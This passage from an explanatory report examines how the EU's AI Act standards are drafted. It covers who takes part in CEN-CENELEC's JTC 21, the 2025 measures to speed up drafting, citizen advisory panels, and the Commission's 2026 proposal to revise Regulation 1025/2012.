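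Under the twin track, the Commission itself would oversee choices between lawful options, such as two measures of fairness, after a public debate. It now reviews finished standards, which gives it little say in those choices.

One difficulty is deciding which track a subject belongs on. A standard on logging, for example, covers both the format of log entries, which is mostly an engineering question, and how much personal data to keep about job applicants. Companies and campaigners would have good reason to dispute the classification. Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that the criteria and the procedure need more work.

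The closest trial in AI is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Its independent drafters published successive versions, with the final one appearing eight months after the first draft. Civil society groups got part of what they wanted on discrimination, which is better evidence that a requested change was accepted than any from JTC 21.

But the companies also had their own workshops with the chairs, so an open process led by the Commission would not automatically be equal. The Code is also less detailed than a standard with reproducible tests would have to be.

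The Commission has issued common specifications before, including for certain high-risk medical tests, so it knows how to adopt them. It would have to pay about €1.7 million, plus the costs of staff and consultations, for as much expert time as JTC 21's most active volunteers give for free.

### Support for poorer countries

Training and travel grants can help a country that already has a vote take part in drafting. ISO has long offered developing countries training and some sponsored travel, and it has paired their standards bodies with more experienced ones, as it did with Brazil and Sweden. For ISO 26000, it also had a fund to help people from developing countries and non-profit organisations attend.

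Travel is easier to fund than an expert's time. Two trips might cost €6,000 a year, while one day a week of an expert's time costs about €37,000 at the European rate used above. Remote meetings remove only the travel cost. In a country with only a few dozen AI specialists, the expert may also be teaching at a university and advising the government.

A useful grant would pay a local university or consumer group to follow one standard from the first draft to the last. A funder could measure the result by how many of the country's comments the committee accepted, since the number of countries at a plenary is a poor measure of who influenced the text.

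### Public seats at government AI institutes

The NIST consortium already gives civil society organisations a place at a government AI institute, but no vote. Its first members included three civil rights organisations, but in 2025 NIST removed "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted members to contribute.

An institute could instead recruit members of the public to advise on value judgments. NICE, the body that recommends which treatments England's health service should pay for, set up a Citizens Council of 30 people in 2002. In 2006 most of its members favoured giving some extra priority to people in immediate danger of dying. The council gave the public a way to express a view, but NICE kept the decision and did not adopt this priority as a rule, because money spent on one patient is not available for others.

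A similar panel could advise an AI institute on which harms to test for first, at a modest cost in fees and travel. It would work less well for secret tests, because members would need security clearance to see how an institute measures a model's hacking ability, and could not then tell the public what they thought of it. A panel would also have little effect if ministers had already decided what the institute should study.

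### Did the rush to finish the AI standards narrow the drafting?

CEN and CENELEC's attempts to speed up the AI Act standards probably narrowed the drafting, at least on paper. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 11* (2025) describes two decisions by their technical board:

1. On 30 September 2025, it stopped registering new AI projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. The pause lasts until the public enquiry on the requested standards is complete.
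2. In mid-October, it allowed drafts to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry vote. It also asked JTC 21 to form small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

The small groups would then send their drafts to the full working groups "for information and final comments". A consumer expert outside the small group could still object to a clause, but only once the text was nearly finished. Newcomers had little chance of joining because the groups were for people who were already active. However, the change could be smaller than it sounds, because about 15 experts may already have been doing most of the drafting.

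Some working group members raised concerns. ETUC reports, without giving details, that the committee's chair prepared a plan that took these concerns into account. The membership of the small groups is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the groups included anyone representing consumers or workers. ANEC may well have had someone in them, since it already had active experts in every working group.

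Skipping the final vote also removes the Annex III organisations' second opportunity to submit an Opinion.

Time pressure affected the content of at least one draft. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter Edition 12* (2025) reports that the group on risk management had set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks to finish its main standard sooner, and planned to return to them in 2026. The catalogue could be particularly useful to a small developer who doesn't know which harms to look for.

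At its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, the committee also adopted a calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. Time limits are sensible when a group has hundreds of comments to answer, but they favour people who can work on the standard full-time.

It isn't clear that these measures saved much time. Nearly a year after Copenhagen, EN 18286 was still the only finished harmonised standard. Its working group had unanimously agreed on the draft by 14 October 2025, so the small drafting groups can't be credited with it. The other drafts might have been later without the changes.

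### Would more participants cause more delay?

More participants usually means more comments to answer, and ISO 26000 was slow. But JTC 21's first harmonised standard came from a working group whose convenor represents small firms, and the consumer group ANEC took part from the beginning. That standard, on quality management, may have been easier to finish than the others because ISO already had similar texts. Even so, it is not evidence that small firms and consumers caused the delays.

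The Commission told the Copenhagen meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was largely responsible. That is a reasonable objection to adding people who can't help with drafting. A consumer organisation can answer this objection by hiring someone with the right knowledge, as ANEC advises groups without such staff to do. Training also helps, though a two-day course for nine people won't enable all of them to write a test for neural networks.

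Engineers have gaps in their knowledge too, including about the law. In late 2025, the Commission found that the cybersecurity draft needed several improvements before it could become a harmonised standard, and the group drafting it began a rewrite. People who understood the AI Act's legal requirements might have saved the drafters some of that work. In its survey, JTC 21's inclusiveness group asked members how well they knew the Act and fundamental rights, which suggests that it also saw a lack of legal knowledge as part of the problem.

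A shortage of contributors can also give civil society groups an opportunity. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the standard on data sets needed more contributions. A group that proposed a well-written clause on representativeness would have faced less competition there than in a crowded working group. Groups that propose text are also harder to treat as token participants than groups that only attend.

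### The revision of Regulation 1025/2012

The EU is replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation, and the new law could change who helps write later AI standards. The Commission evaluated the 2012 regulation in 2025 and held a public consultation that autumn. The EESC is an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups. Its *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) describes a March 2026 expert hearing where speed and inclusiveness were among the main subjects.

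Speed was a strong motive for the revision. The European Commission counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers in the single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, which represents occupational safety interests in German standards work. When the Commission (2025) opened the consultation, it also promised a more inclusive process, "especially for SMEs and startups".

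It presented the proposal on 6 October 2026. The main measures are as follows, according to EUbusiness:

| Subject | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Speed | Clearer deadlines, which with other measures should cut the average time for a standard from six years to four |
| Participation | Stronger duties on European and national bodies to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities |
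| Openness | New transparency and accountability requirements |
| Access | Free access to standards developed under EU law, through dedicated repositories |
| Alternatives | Common specifications as a "targeted fallback measure", and a role for other standards organisations in urgent or highly specialised work |

The duty to ensure participation sounds stronger than the present duty to encourage and facilitate it, but how much it changes will depend on what counts as effective participation. If a national body can comply by reporting how many committees have a consumer member, it may do little more than it does now.

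The proposal also includes an Expert Centre on European Standardisation to provide "strategic steering", according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC had asked more specifically for a permanent, multidisciplinary team of experts within the Commission to replace the outside consultants who assess standards. It also warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

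Small-business organisations welcomed parts of the proposal but feared that it could reduce their role. According to their press release, EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the text seems to limit stakeholder organisations to standards the Commission has requested. If EU funding followed the same limit, SBS could find it harder to pay for experts at SC 42. SBS would then not see some international texts until JTC 21 was about to adopt them.

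The organisations also worry about who will pay for free access. National bodies use sales of standards to support their work. If the EU compensates them from the existing standardisation budget, less money may be left for small firms' experts, and small firms could then have less say in writing the rules, even if free access gives them better information about them.

Small-business organisations also worry that using common specifications as more than a last resort, or relying on additional standards organisations, would fragment the system. More organisations would mean more meetings for groups that already have too few people. Yeung and Shaw's twin-track proposal conflicts with this position because it would make common specifications the normal route for subjects such as AI and fundamental rights. The Commission's proposal is closer to the small-business position.

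In early December 2026, the European Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal and could change its text. On 3 December, SBS and two other business organisations again called for stronger representation of small firms, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). EU laws of this kind often take more than a year to pass, so JTC 21 will probably finish most of its current AI drafts under the old rules.
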